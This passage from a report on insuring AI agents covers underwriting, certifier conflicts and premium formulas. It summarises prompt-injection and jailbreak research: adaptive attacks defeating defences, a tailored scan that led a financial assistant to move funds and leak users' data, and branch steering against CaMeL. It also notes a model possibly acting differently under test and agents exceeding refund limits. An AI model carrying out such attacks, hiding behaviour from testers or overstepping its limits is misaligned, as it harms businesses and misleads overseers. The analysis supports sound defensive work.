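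Armilla tests AI models for vulnerabilities before it agrees to cover them, and checks whether the applicant manages risk in line with international standards. It declines anything connected with medical diagnosis or mental health. Among these insurers, Armilla uses testing most directly, because it both examines the system and decides whether to offer cover. But it hasn't told the press how many failures it will accept. The shop would also need to ask whether Armilla tests the refund agent with its payment software or only the underlying model.

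Munich Re covers both companies that build AI models and companies that use them. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, told Newsmax that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors, because models are statistical. An insurer that takes this view will care more about how often a model errs in normal use than about whether an attacker can ever break it, so it will need a performance evaluation rather than a red team. Munich Re also sells reinsurance, which is insurance for other insurers, so a fault in a popular model could cause it losses through both its own policies and those of the insurers it backs.

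Brokers can also add cover for AI losses to an ordinary policy. Founder Shield writes "AI malfunction and hallucination" into professional services policies, which pay for losses that a business causes its clients. For a higher price, it can extend the cover to mistakes such as an AI system ordering too much stock. The refund agent would make a similar mistake if it repaid everyone who had bought from a faulty batch. The shop would need to check that the extension covers money the agent gives away as well as money it overspends.

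General insurers have mostly dealt with AI through the wording of their policies. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. AIG said at the time that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, but in October 2026 it told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The two statements may refer to different wordings, but policyholders who were reassured by the first have reason to reread their policies.

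*Agentic AI and the law*, written by Artzt and deVadoss in mid-2026, goes further and says that most large insurers have adopted ISO's generative AI wording or something broader. That is hard to reconcile with the Verisk executive's statement in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using the forms.

The table shows what these companies have told the press or regulators about their practice.

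| Insurer | What it tests or asks for | What it covers | What it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers behind the ElevenLabs policy | An AIUC-1 certificate | Actions of voice agents, such as giving customers wrong information | Not stated |
| Armilla | Its own tests of the model; risk management that meets international standards | AI mistakes | Medical diagnosis, mental health |
| Munich Re | Not stated | Losses of companies that build or use AI models | Not stated |
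| QBE | Not stated | Conventional cyber incidents caused by AI, under its cyber policies | Not stated |
| WR Berkley | No test, where its absolute exclusion applies | Nothing that the exclusion reaches | Almost any use of AI, under errors-and-omissions and directors' policies |

An absolute exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so neither gains anything from a good test result. Insurers use it partly because they fear losses across many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but they worry about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims. Even if every company had a well-tested agent, the insurer would still be exposed to the model they all share.

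Some newer policies could give testing a larger role. Cowbell's planned cover for agents that exceed their authority would require the insurer to judge how often that happens. Harbor proposes to monitor agents continuously, which could catch a change that a quarterly test would miss. Both are too new to have a claims record.

### Who pays the certifier, and who pays the claims

The shop chooses its auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited. Zeltser considers this risky because auditors compete for repeat business. He says firms promising "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's data security controls. An AIUC-1 auditor who insisted on reading every tool log might lose the shop's business to one who sampled a few.

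AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that hold them. No outside body governs the rules, as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants does for SOC 2. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, AIUC helps an applicant fix its weaknesses and then judges whether the fixes worked. It also gains a potential insurance customer whenever it issues a certificate.

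Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Like a company selling bonds, the shop pays for the assessment and wants a good result, while an insurer or customer relies on the assessment.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. Kvist similarly told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This argument would be strong if AIUC paid the claims itself, unlike rating agencies, which didn't have to repay investors when bonds they had rated highly went bad.

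However, other companies seem to carry most of the risk. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC as earning commission on policies that a partner insurer carries, plus contingent commission, an extra payment that usually depends on claims staying low. This is a single account, from a blog post by a company that sells AI security products, but it fits AIUC's statement that "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs cover. It also fits AIUC's size. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million, which is less than a single claim could cost under the largest AI policies on the market, whose limits are $50 million.

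As an invented example, suppose an insurer sells fifty policies to certified companies for $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. AIUC earns 15% of this as commission, and another 5% if claims stay below half of the premiums. If one certified agent then causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays $5 million. AIUC keeps its $150,000 commission and loses the $50,000 bonus, which is 1% of what the insurer pays.

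This kind of bonus discourages frequent moderate losses more than rare disasters. If fifty shops each lose $11,000 to bad refunds, claims total $550,000 and AIUC loses its bonus. A $5 million data leak would also cost AIUC no more than the bonus. Because leaks are rare, AIUC would probably keep its bonus in most years even if testing for them were lax.

A large loss would still hurt AIUC in the longer run, because the insurer could demand better terms or stop working with it, and other companies would have less reason to want the certificate. AIUC might therefore be careful even though it doesn't pay claims. But rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and that didn't make them careful enough. The risk of losing the insurer's business also gives AIUC a reason to test well only if the insurer can tell whether a loss came from bad testing or bad luck, which is hard to judge from one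 large claim in a small group of policies.

The reply also doesn't address certified companies that buy no insurance. According to Limebear, a successful applicant receives an audit report, a certificate and a badge for its sales material. A company may want the badge only because its customers ask for it. If that company buys no insurance and its agent later causes a loss, AIUC has no commission at stake.

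AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and said that certificates should inform, not replace, an institution's judgement. It also said that an assessment's scope, methods, findings and conflicts of interest should be transparent. The ElevenLabs announcements give the public far less than this, though the insurer may have seen everything. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its commission terms, the share of losses it bears and the number of applicants that fail.

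### Would an insurer be a better judge?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the example of credit ratings to argue that whoever pays for a mistake should choose who assesses the developers of the most advanced AI models. Several American proposals would have government-licensed private organisations certify these developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that may approve up to five. Developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose business. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

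The argument also applies to the shop, although nobody requires it to buy insurance. An auditor who overlooks the missing date check still gets paid and may never hear about the thief who finds it, but an insurer that overlooks it may have to pay for the refunds. The insurer therefore has a reason to spend money on a better test, up to the amount the test is likely to save in claims.

Having money at stake doesn't make an insurer good at judging AI agents, though. Many investors who lost money in 2008 had relied on credit ratings instead of examining the bonds. An insurer with no AI specialists might rely on a certificate in the same way. If it accepts an AIUC-1 certificate without seeing the failure rates, it bears the losses from agents that another company judged to be safe.

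An insurer can also protect its capital without judging risk well, by excluding AI, as Berkley has done, or by keeping its limits low. It has a stake in the shop's safety only where its policy covers the losses. If the policy pays up to $1 million for a data leak and nothing for split refunds, the insurer has little reason to test for split refunds and no reason to care how far a leak's losses might exceed $1 million. Customers and other outsiders could still suffer the losses the policy doesn't cover.

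The argument is strongest when the insurer chooses the tester, pays for the work and gets the full results. The insurer would pass the cost on in the premium, and a small policy might not justify more than a few hours of testing. It could reduce that cost by using one testing firm for many similar shops, if it accepts the risk that the firm will miss the same flaw in all of them.

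## Does a good test result predict fewer losses?

No study published by late 2026 appears to compare AI agents' test scores with later insurance claims. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to use such scores in underwriting, treat the link as still unknown. They expect the first years of frequent auditing to show which controls reduce losses and which tests are most predictive.

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcome its user cares about, which for an insurer is losses. A test of the refund agent could be accurate and still lack predictive validity. Suppose a red team finds an attack that works 30% of the time but that no thief ever thinks of. Customers discover that the agent will split large refunds, which the red team never tried, and the shop loses $60,000. The red team's result was accurate, but it would not have helped the insurer foresee this loss.

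Nobody could have done a proper study of whether test results predict losses much earlier, because policies that name AI losses are few and recent, companies keep their test results private, and claims under older policies may not record that an agent was involved. For now, underwriters can only consider how a passed test might mislead them and how well security tests have predicted cyber insurance claims.

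### Attackers who study the defence

Trout and colleagues compare red teaming with crash-testing cars. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in vehicles from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of the improvement to design changes that insurers' crash ratings prompted. The comparison is imperfect, because a thief who fails to fool the refund agent can change his method, while a car's rating has little effect on the hazards it meets.

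In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add instructions to the model, for example by marking which text it can trust. Some train the model on examples of attacks, and others put a separate filter in front of it. The remaining two rely on a secret check. One of these, MELON, runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection.

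The researchers attacked these defences in a loop, scoring each attempt and revising the most promising ones. Depending on the test, they had a language model do the revising, trained the attacking model on its own results, or used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence they picked the methods they thought most likely to beat it, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

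The table gives their results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the automated search could make up to 800 tries at each test case. The median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
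| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The defences rank in nearly the same order by the success rate of the fixed attack as by that of the search, so the fixed attack gave some indication of which defence was stronger. It didn't show how strong any of them was, and an underwriter who saw only its results would think MELON and PIGuard almost perfect. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, it didn't even help with the ranking, because it never succeeded against any defence, while the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

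PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also cut the number of ordinary jobs the agent completed by almost half. A shop would probably switch off a filter that reduced the number of refunds its agent completed by that much.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately use a strict standard, counting a defence as broken if any adaptive method beats it. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they gave their search the filters' confidence scores as feedback. A thief emailing the refund agent would see only its replies and might need dozens of emails, which an alert shop could notice. But if the shop uses a public model and a published filter, he might be able to practise on his own copy and then need only one email.

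Insurers also pay for thefts by unskilled attackers, so a defence that skilled attackers can beat may still save money. In the competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, on the one pair of tasks where the organisers tried it. These comparisons are rough, however. On another pair of tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the two sets of attempts probably differed in who made them or how practised the attackers were.

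The researchers did not test a stronger type of defence, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted text then can't add a step, so most of their attacks would certainly have failed. Several of the researchers had helped to develop one such defence, CaMeL. Trout and colleagues write that it gives deterministic guarantees, meaning that some attacks can't work however they are worded, and advise underwriters to reflect this in the premium. Nasr and colleagues caution that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The refund agent can't plan everything in advance, but the shop could still fix part of the plan, so that the agent always checks the order's date before it makes a payment.

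The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones resist injection much better, at least when the attacks are known ones.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that human experts attack each system with full knowledge of its defences. In their study, human competitors and an automated search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. That compares many people with a single automated run, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in only 75%. For an insurer with a small budget, automated search followed by a few days of expert work may be a reasonable compromise.

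### A low score for a dangerous agent

A tester can also choose the wrong attacks for the system. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two scans of a financial assistant that the company built for its own research. The assistant could verify users, check balances, withdraw money and run database queries. The first scan used a standard library of attacks and gave the assistant a risk score of 11 out of 100, which the company rates as low.

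In the second scan, the testing program first asked the assistant what it could do. From the answers, the program identified the four tools, the layout of the database and the lack of a limit on the rate of requests. It then wrote attacks based on this information, and the risk score was 71, which the company rates as high. One attack, a role-play with invented authorisation, succeeded on the fifth attempt. The assistant reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the logs confirmed that it had changed balances. In another attack, the assistant gave three users' balances and full transaction histories to someone who claimed to be doing a forensic investigation.

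The standard library did find some weaknesses. It got the assistant to reveal its instructions every time and to obey injected instructions in about 20% of attempts. But its attempts to elicit harmful content all failed, and the overall score was low. An underwriter who asked for the results by category would have seen the 20% success rate for injected instructions. In the refund example, a similar library might show that the agent never insults customers or explains how to make a weapon, which is useful but has little to do with refunds on old orders.

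Palo Alto Networks sells the tailored scan and also built the target, an assistant that was unusually easy to attack because it ran whatever database queries users asked for and blocked only three keywords. A single example can't show how often a standard library would miss something this serious. It also doesn't show how much of the higher score came from knowledge of the system and how much from persistence, both of which the company credits.

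Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* explains that customers can also change the score by correcting verdicts they think are wrong and recalculating the result. This is reasonable because automated graders make mistakes, but a customer could also use it to turn unwelcome findings into passes. An insurer should ask for the downloaded report as well as the score, because the report records the original verdict, the correction, who made it and when.

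### After the test

The shop may change its agent after the test, and a good result may not hold for a new model. With Spotlighting as the defence, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changes can also help, and Palo Alto Networks reports that adding reasoning, a document search and a set of instructions made its assistant more resistant to requests for harmful content.

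One remedy is to repeat the tests every quarter and after any material change. Another is live monitoring, which cyber insurers already use to scan their customers' networks. Trout and colleagues suggest that model suppliers could share data with insurers, including the model version in use, whether content filters are on, which tools the agent calls and whether human approvals happen as designed. With this data, the refund agent's insurer could quickly spot a new model or a sudden rise in second refunds on the same order. But it might not see that the shop had switched off the date check, which runs in the shop's own payment software, so it would need data from that software too.

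Vendors may also tune their products to known attacks, intentionally or not. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, followed the injected instructions in only 2% of the fixed attacks in its published AgentDojo results, but in 96% of the attacks from the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Insurance could make the problem worse. If an insurer published the 500 attacks it uses to set premiums, every vendor would have a reason to train against them.

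The insurer could keep some of its attacks secret. Suppose the refund agent obeys 1% of the published attacks and 20% of the secret ones, and the two sets are otherwise similar. The gap would suggest that the agent had been tuned to the published attacks, and the 20% would be the better guide to how it would handle new ones. But secret attacks become less effective over time, as those collected for *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* did against Claude models, so the insurer would need to keep adding new ones.

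A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, as AISI thought GPT-6 Astra might have done. Testers can at least avoid obvious clues, such as a sandbox where every customer is called Test User and every order costs $100. Old customer complaints with the names changed would be more convincing.

The shop can then check the test against real work. If the agent exceeds its limit in none of 500 sandbox cases but in 10 of the next 500 similar live cases, the sandbox test underestimated how often the agent oversteps. This comparison is more useful for overstepping, which can happen in any week's work, than for attacks, because the shop may receive few attacks and fail to notice the ones that succeed.

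### Controls and claims in cyber insurance

The nearest evidence comes from cyber insurance, where there are enough claims to compare with what insurers knew about their customers' security. The broker Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims data. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations that ran red-team tests and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack, consistently did better.

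Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, reports that organisations which regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This difference is modest. If 4% of the other organisations had such an event in a year, about 3.5% of those that rehearsed would. The finding is about whether organisations held exercises, not how well they did in them, and it relies on what they reported about themselves.

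Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) notes that, oddly, companies that rehearse their response plans are less likely to make a breach claim at all, even though these plans deal with what happens after a breach. A quick response may stop a small break-in from becoming a claim, or well-run companies may hold rehearsals and also do many other things that keep attackers out. In either case, rehearsals would help an insurer choose lower-risk customers. But if good management is the real cause, an insurer that required badly run companies to hold rehearsals would see little benefit.

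Some controls had much larger effects. Marsh McLennan (2023) found that organisations with automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident, a far larger difference than for any other control in the study. Automated hardening enforces rules through software, as the shop's payment system does with its refund limit, but a refund limit wouldn't necessarily have as large an effect.

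The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re used scans instead of questionnaires. Its *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) used data from the security-ratings company Bitsight on how organisations' systems looked from the internet. The sample covered 62,000 organisations in 67 countries, according to Global Reinsurance. According to the broker's summary, *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers*, the analysts compared security at the time of underwriting with the claims that followed. The timing matters because a company often improves its security after a claim, and a later scan would make it look safer than it had been.

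Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) reports that the fifth of companies with the weakest controls were almost seven times more likely to file a claim than the fifth with the strongest. *Gallagher Re's Scanning the Horizon*, published by Bitsight, states that an insurer could use scan data to turn away the riskiest companies and reduce its loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, by up to 16.4%.

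This is good evidence that a technical assessment can help predict insurance losses. But Bitsight sells such ratings, and one of the strongest predictors was the number of internet addresses a company has. Large companies tend to have more addresses, so part of the forecast may reflect size, which an insurer already knows. Another predictor in the study, how quickly a company installs security updates, is closer to a test result.

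Other ordinary facts about a company are related to claims. Moody's, the credit-rating company, worked with one large insurer and found significant relationships between claims and a company's age, number of employees and probability of default. A study that ignored these facts could credit a security score for differences in claims that these facts explain.

Evidence that one vendor's scores predict losses may not apply to another vendor's scores. Gallagher Re's *Cyber security risk selection* (2022) found that scanning vendors scored the same company inconsistently, and that the scores depended heavily on how each vendor calculated them. Scores for agents are likely to vary in the same way, since Palo Alto Networks' own products gave one assistant scores of 11 and 71.

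Scans may predict cyber claims partly because criminals looking for easy targets can find the same weaknesses from outside. Anyone can email the refund agent, so a simple outside test might similarly predict losses from planted instructions. It would be much less likely to predict losses from split refunds or a mass refund for a faulty batch, which need no attacker.

### What loss ratios can't separate

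Trout and colleagues suggest, based on loss ratios, that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims. They divided the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in American regulators' data into quartiles by loss ratio. Between 2018 and 2024, the best quartile's loss ratio was consistently more than 20% lower than the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware.

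The comparison can't establish that, because the insurers in the best quarter were chosen by their loss ratios. Some gap would appear even if all 20 were equally good. Suppose each collects $10 million in premiums a year and expects five independent claims of $1 million each. By luck alone, the five insurers with the fewest claims would pay out roughly 25% of their premiums on average, and the five with the most would pay out nearly 80%. Real insurers usually have more claims of smaller amounts, which reduces the role of luck, but a surge of large ransomware claims increases it. A fairer comparison would identify careful insurers by how they underwrite before looking at their claims.

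Loss ratios also depend on price. An insurer that pays $4 million in claims and collects $10 million in premiums has a loss ratio of 40%. If it raises prices and collects $16 million, the ratio falls to 25% even though its customers are no safer. Claims and prices don't always move together. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, shows that the number of claims rose almost 40% in 2024 while premiums fell 7%.

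Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such wide differences. They point to Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with security services and report low loss ratios. But these insurers also choose their customers, set prices, require controls and give advice, so we can't tell from their results how much each of these contributes. Red teaming is at most a small part of what they do.

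A German survey in a report by the insurer Allianz found that over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. This comparison is more relevant than a loss ratio because premiums don't affect it. However, insurers may have caused the difference by requiring businesses to improve their security before accepting them, or the businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

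Many scholars, including Josephine Wolff and others cited by Trout and colleagues, doubt that cyber insurers make their customers safer. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, because a gang may expect an insured company to pay a larger ransom. Another is that when insurers are competing hard, one that insists on better security may lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think minimum requirements could have spread multi-factor login much earlier and softened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. Even the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, calls cyber insurance's potential to improve security "still under-realised".

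These doubts are about whether insurers prevent losses, not whether they can predict them. Scans could identify the companies most likely to file claims even if insurers never persuaded a customer to install an update. If the same is true of agents, an insurer could use test results to choose its customers without making any agent safer.

### A study that could settle the question for agents

The study should begin with one type of agent, such as those that pay refunds, because other types, such as coding agents, lose money in different ways. Several insurers would need to pool their applicants. Before cover begins, an independent laboratory would test every agent by the same method, using attacks that no vendor has seen. It would not share the scores with the insurers.

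The scores need to stay secret because using them would spoil the comparison. If the insurers rejected every shop with a bad score, nobody would learn how many claims those shops would have made. And if a shop added the missing date check after the test, its losses would fall and the bad score would look like a false alarm. But the laboratory couldn't reasonably hide a flaw that lets strangers take the shop's money. It should report serious flaws at once, test the repaired agent and use the new score.

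The researchers would then count losses for at least a year. Insurance claims would leave out losses too small for the policy to cover, so the researchers should also count improper payments in the shops' records. Whoever decides whether an agent caused a loss shouldn't know the agent's test score. The researchers would also need each shop's size, age, finances, number of refunds, refund limit and use of human approval, so they could compare shops that differ mainly in their test results.

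Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of shops with good scores and 4% of those with bad scores make a claim in a year. The researchers would need about 1,140 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they counted small losses. If 20% of shops with good scores and 30% of those with bad scores had at least one improper payment, about 290 shops in each group would be enough.

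Those numbers are based on the assumption that losses at different shops are independent. If attackers used one template to rob 300 shops running the same model, the result would be closer to one observation than to 300. The study should therefore include several models, but even then it couldn't establish much about rare failures that hit everyone at once.

The researchers could add an experiment to find out whether testing prevents losses. They would randomly assign half of another group of shops to receive a full red team and help with repairs, and the other half to receive a questionnaire and a standard scan. Random assignment would make it unlikely that differences in management or size explained a large gap in losses.

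The agents would change during the study, so the laboratory should test them every quarter and match each loss to the agent's most recent score. Many of the models would be out of date by the time the results appeared, so the useful finding would be whether testing with new, secret attacks designed for each agent continues to predict losses as the models change.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, then check their forecasts on shops that weren't in the data behind those forecasts. Forecasts that use the test scores should also be more accurate than forecasts from information that costs almost nothing to collect, such as a shop's sales and refund limit. If they aren't, an insurer could ask for those two numbers instead of paying for a red team.

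## Can test results set a price?

Insurers have to quote premiums before anyone has run such a study. Trout and colleagues propose a formula in which test results replace some of the missing claims data:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They offer it as a sketch, without numbers. A tester can supply some, but not all, of the numbers for the refund agent.

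### The terms of the formula

The expected loss is the probability of a failure per unit of use, multiplied by the amount of use (exposure) and the cost of one failure (severity). There is little data on what agents' failures cost, so Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity from the cost of similar human mistakes. For example, a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or company size, but Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct count of use, such as calls to the model, which would stop light users from subsidising heavy ones.

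The next three terms adjust the expected loss. The system term reflects the agent's design and safeguards. The sector term reflects the industry it works in, since a mistake in financial services may also bring in a regulator. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance that one cause will hit many policyholders at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes the profit a share of the premium.

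Suppose the refund agent's expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, makes no change for the sector, adds 25% for accumulation and wants a 10% margin. The premium is $10,000 × 0.8 × 1 × 1.25 ÷ 0.9, or about $11,100. The formula leaves out expenses such as commission and claims handling. If these took another 30% of the premium, the insurer would have to charge about $16,700. A $15,000 red-team test would cost nearly as much as that premium.

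An underwriter who uses the system term carelessly can count a safeguard twice. If the tester measured the attack success rate with the shop's firewall on, that rate already includes the firewall's benefit, and a discount for the firewall would count that benefit again. The discount should cover only safeguards that the test left out.

### How often and how badly

Trout and colleagues use performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails, and red teaming to put an upper bound on how badly it fails. This works well enough for ordinary mistakes. If the refund agent makes three wrong refunds in a thousand realistic test complaints, at an average cost of $60 each, it will make about 150 in the 50,000 complaints the shop handles each year, at a total cost of $9,000.

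How often attacks cause losses depends on how many there are and what share succeed. A performance evaluation contains no attacks, so the red team has to supply part of the frequency estimate as well as the severity estimate. A performance evaluation can also reveal a severe loss, for instance if one honest complaint leads the agent to refund everyone who bought from a faulty batch.

The claim about severity has a deeper problem, which is that the worst loss a red team causes is only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Another team might cause a larger one. A clean test makes the rare, very large losses in the tail less likely but doesn't rule them out, although Trout and colleagues write that a system which leaks no sensitive data under sustained attack has "a meaningfully truncated tail risk". If a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to extract the shop's order histories and all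 of them fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 100 attempts in a year would have a 26% chance of causing at least one leak. If a leak costs $1 million, the test is consistent with an expected loss anywhere from zero to about $260,000.

A limit outside the model can prevent that loss. If the database lets the agent open only the order under discussion, no wording in an email can make the agent copy out the rest. The tester can check this without the model, by using the agent's login to request another customer's order. The database software might still have a bug, and somebody could change the permission later, but the underwriter no longer has to guess how the model will respond to future emails.

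A successful red-team attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. A single successful extraction proves that a $1 million leak is possible, even if the agent resisted the other 999 attempts.

### The number that no test supplies

Suppose a shop writes its $200 refund limit only in the agent's instructions, so a successful attacker gets $2,000 on average. The agent has one million conversations a year, and testing shows that 0.5% of attacks succeed. The expected loss depends on how many conversations are attacks.

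| Attacks in a year | Expected successes | Expected loss at $2,000 each | Expected loss at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | $100 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The test gives the same 0.5% in every row, so it can't show which row applies. An underwriter who applied that 0.5% to all one million conversations would be treating every customer as a thief, and would get an expected loss of $10 million.

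The shop can roughly estimate the attack rate from the number of false claims it received when people handled its refunds. That estimate may be too low, because a thief can send emails to an agent automatically, and news of a trick that works can spread quickly. An underwriter might therefore assume a 90% chance of a year with 10 attacks and a 10% chance of a year with 1,000. The expected loss is then $1,090, of which $1,000 comes from the bad year. If a longer test showed that the success rate was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $872. If the chance of a bad year were 20% instead of 10%, it would rise to $2,080. More testing would do little to narrow the larger uncertainty, which is about the number of attacks.

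Now suppose the shop moves the $200 limit into its payment software. The last column of the table shows that the expected loss falls by 90% at every attack rate, so the underwriter can tell that the shop has become safer without knowing the attack rate. She could miss the improvement if she looked only at the attack success rate, because the agent may still obey 0.5% of attacks.

The saving depends on thieves not changing their behaviour. A thief who used to get $2,000 from one success may now try ten times as often. With 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 again. So the shop also needs a cap on total refunds, for example $10,000 a day, that is high enough to cover refunds to honest customers.

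### What structural controls are worth

A refund cap is a structural control, which limits what can happen whatever the model decides. OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing what it is authorised to do there. The system therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its login.

A broader structural control is the "rule of two", which the refund agent breaks because it reads untrusted text, sees customers' data and pays out money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to do all three in a single session only under supervision, such as human approval. Replacing free text with a form of fixed choices would stop customers from explaining unusual problems, and hiding the order records would stop the agent from checking claims. The remaining option is to have staff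 approve each refund. At two minutes each for 50,000 complaints, that would take about 1,670 hours a year and cost $42,000 at $25 an hour. That is far more than the $10,000 the shop expected to lose to 1,000 attacks, so it might reasonably require approval only for larger refunds.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a request without reading it. A shop could follow the rule and still lose money because an employee approved split refunds out of habit.

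CaMeL, the defence that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the untrusted text, such as an order number. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each fact came from and checks the rules before every tool call. Text hidden in a receipt can still change one of those facts.

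The refund agent's plan might be to read the complaint, look up the order, check the date, and either refund the original card or pass the case to staff. A rule could require the card number to come from the order database, so that no receipt could redirect the money. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's own request is trustworthy. The refund agent's users are strangers, so the shop would have to base the plan on its own instructions and treat everything a customer sends as untrusted.

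Even with that change, a customer could lie. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker uses a fake button, for example, to lead an agent to a harmful choice that its plan allows. If the refund agent's plan allows refunds for damaged goods, a faked photo of a broken kettle could similarly lead it to pay a false claim.

Split refunds could also get through, because each $190 refund is within the limit and, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain, CaMeL applies its rules to one tool call at a time. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it starts, so it could forbid a second refund in the same plan. Its check would not cover a second refund that the agent made in another conversation. A cap on the total refunded per order would block the second refund in either case.

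CaMeL also has running costs. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, say that it roughly doubles the number of model calls and requires someone to maintain rules for every tool. They report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but not how many the same agent would have completed without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. If the refund agent completed only 67% of its work, staff would handle about 16,500 complaints a year.

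### Discount or condition?

Trout and colleagues cite two precedents for rewarding strong safeguards: premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance, based on engineers' safety reports, and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. An insurer can calculate the discount for a refund cap instead of borrowing one of these figures. Suppose the shop's total expected loss is $30,000, with $10,000 from attacks on refunds and $20,000 from data leaks and ordinary mistakes. A cap that removes 90% of the refund attack losses reduces the total to $21,000, which would justify a 30% discount.

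*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using insurers' public statements. It found no product that appeared to price the danger of an agent that combines all three powers in the rule of two. It recommends that underwriters consider an agent's architecture when deciding whether to offer cover at all, before treating it as a risk with its own price.

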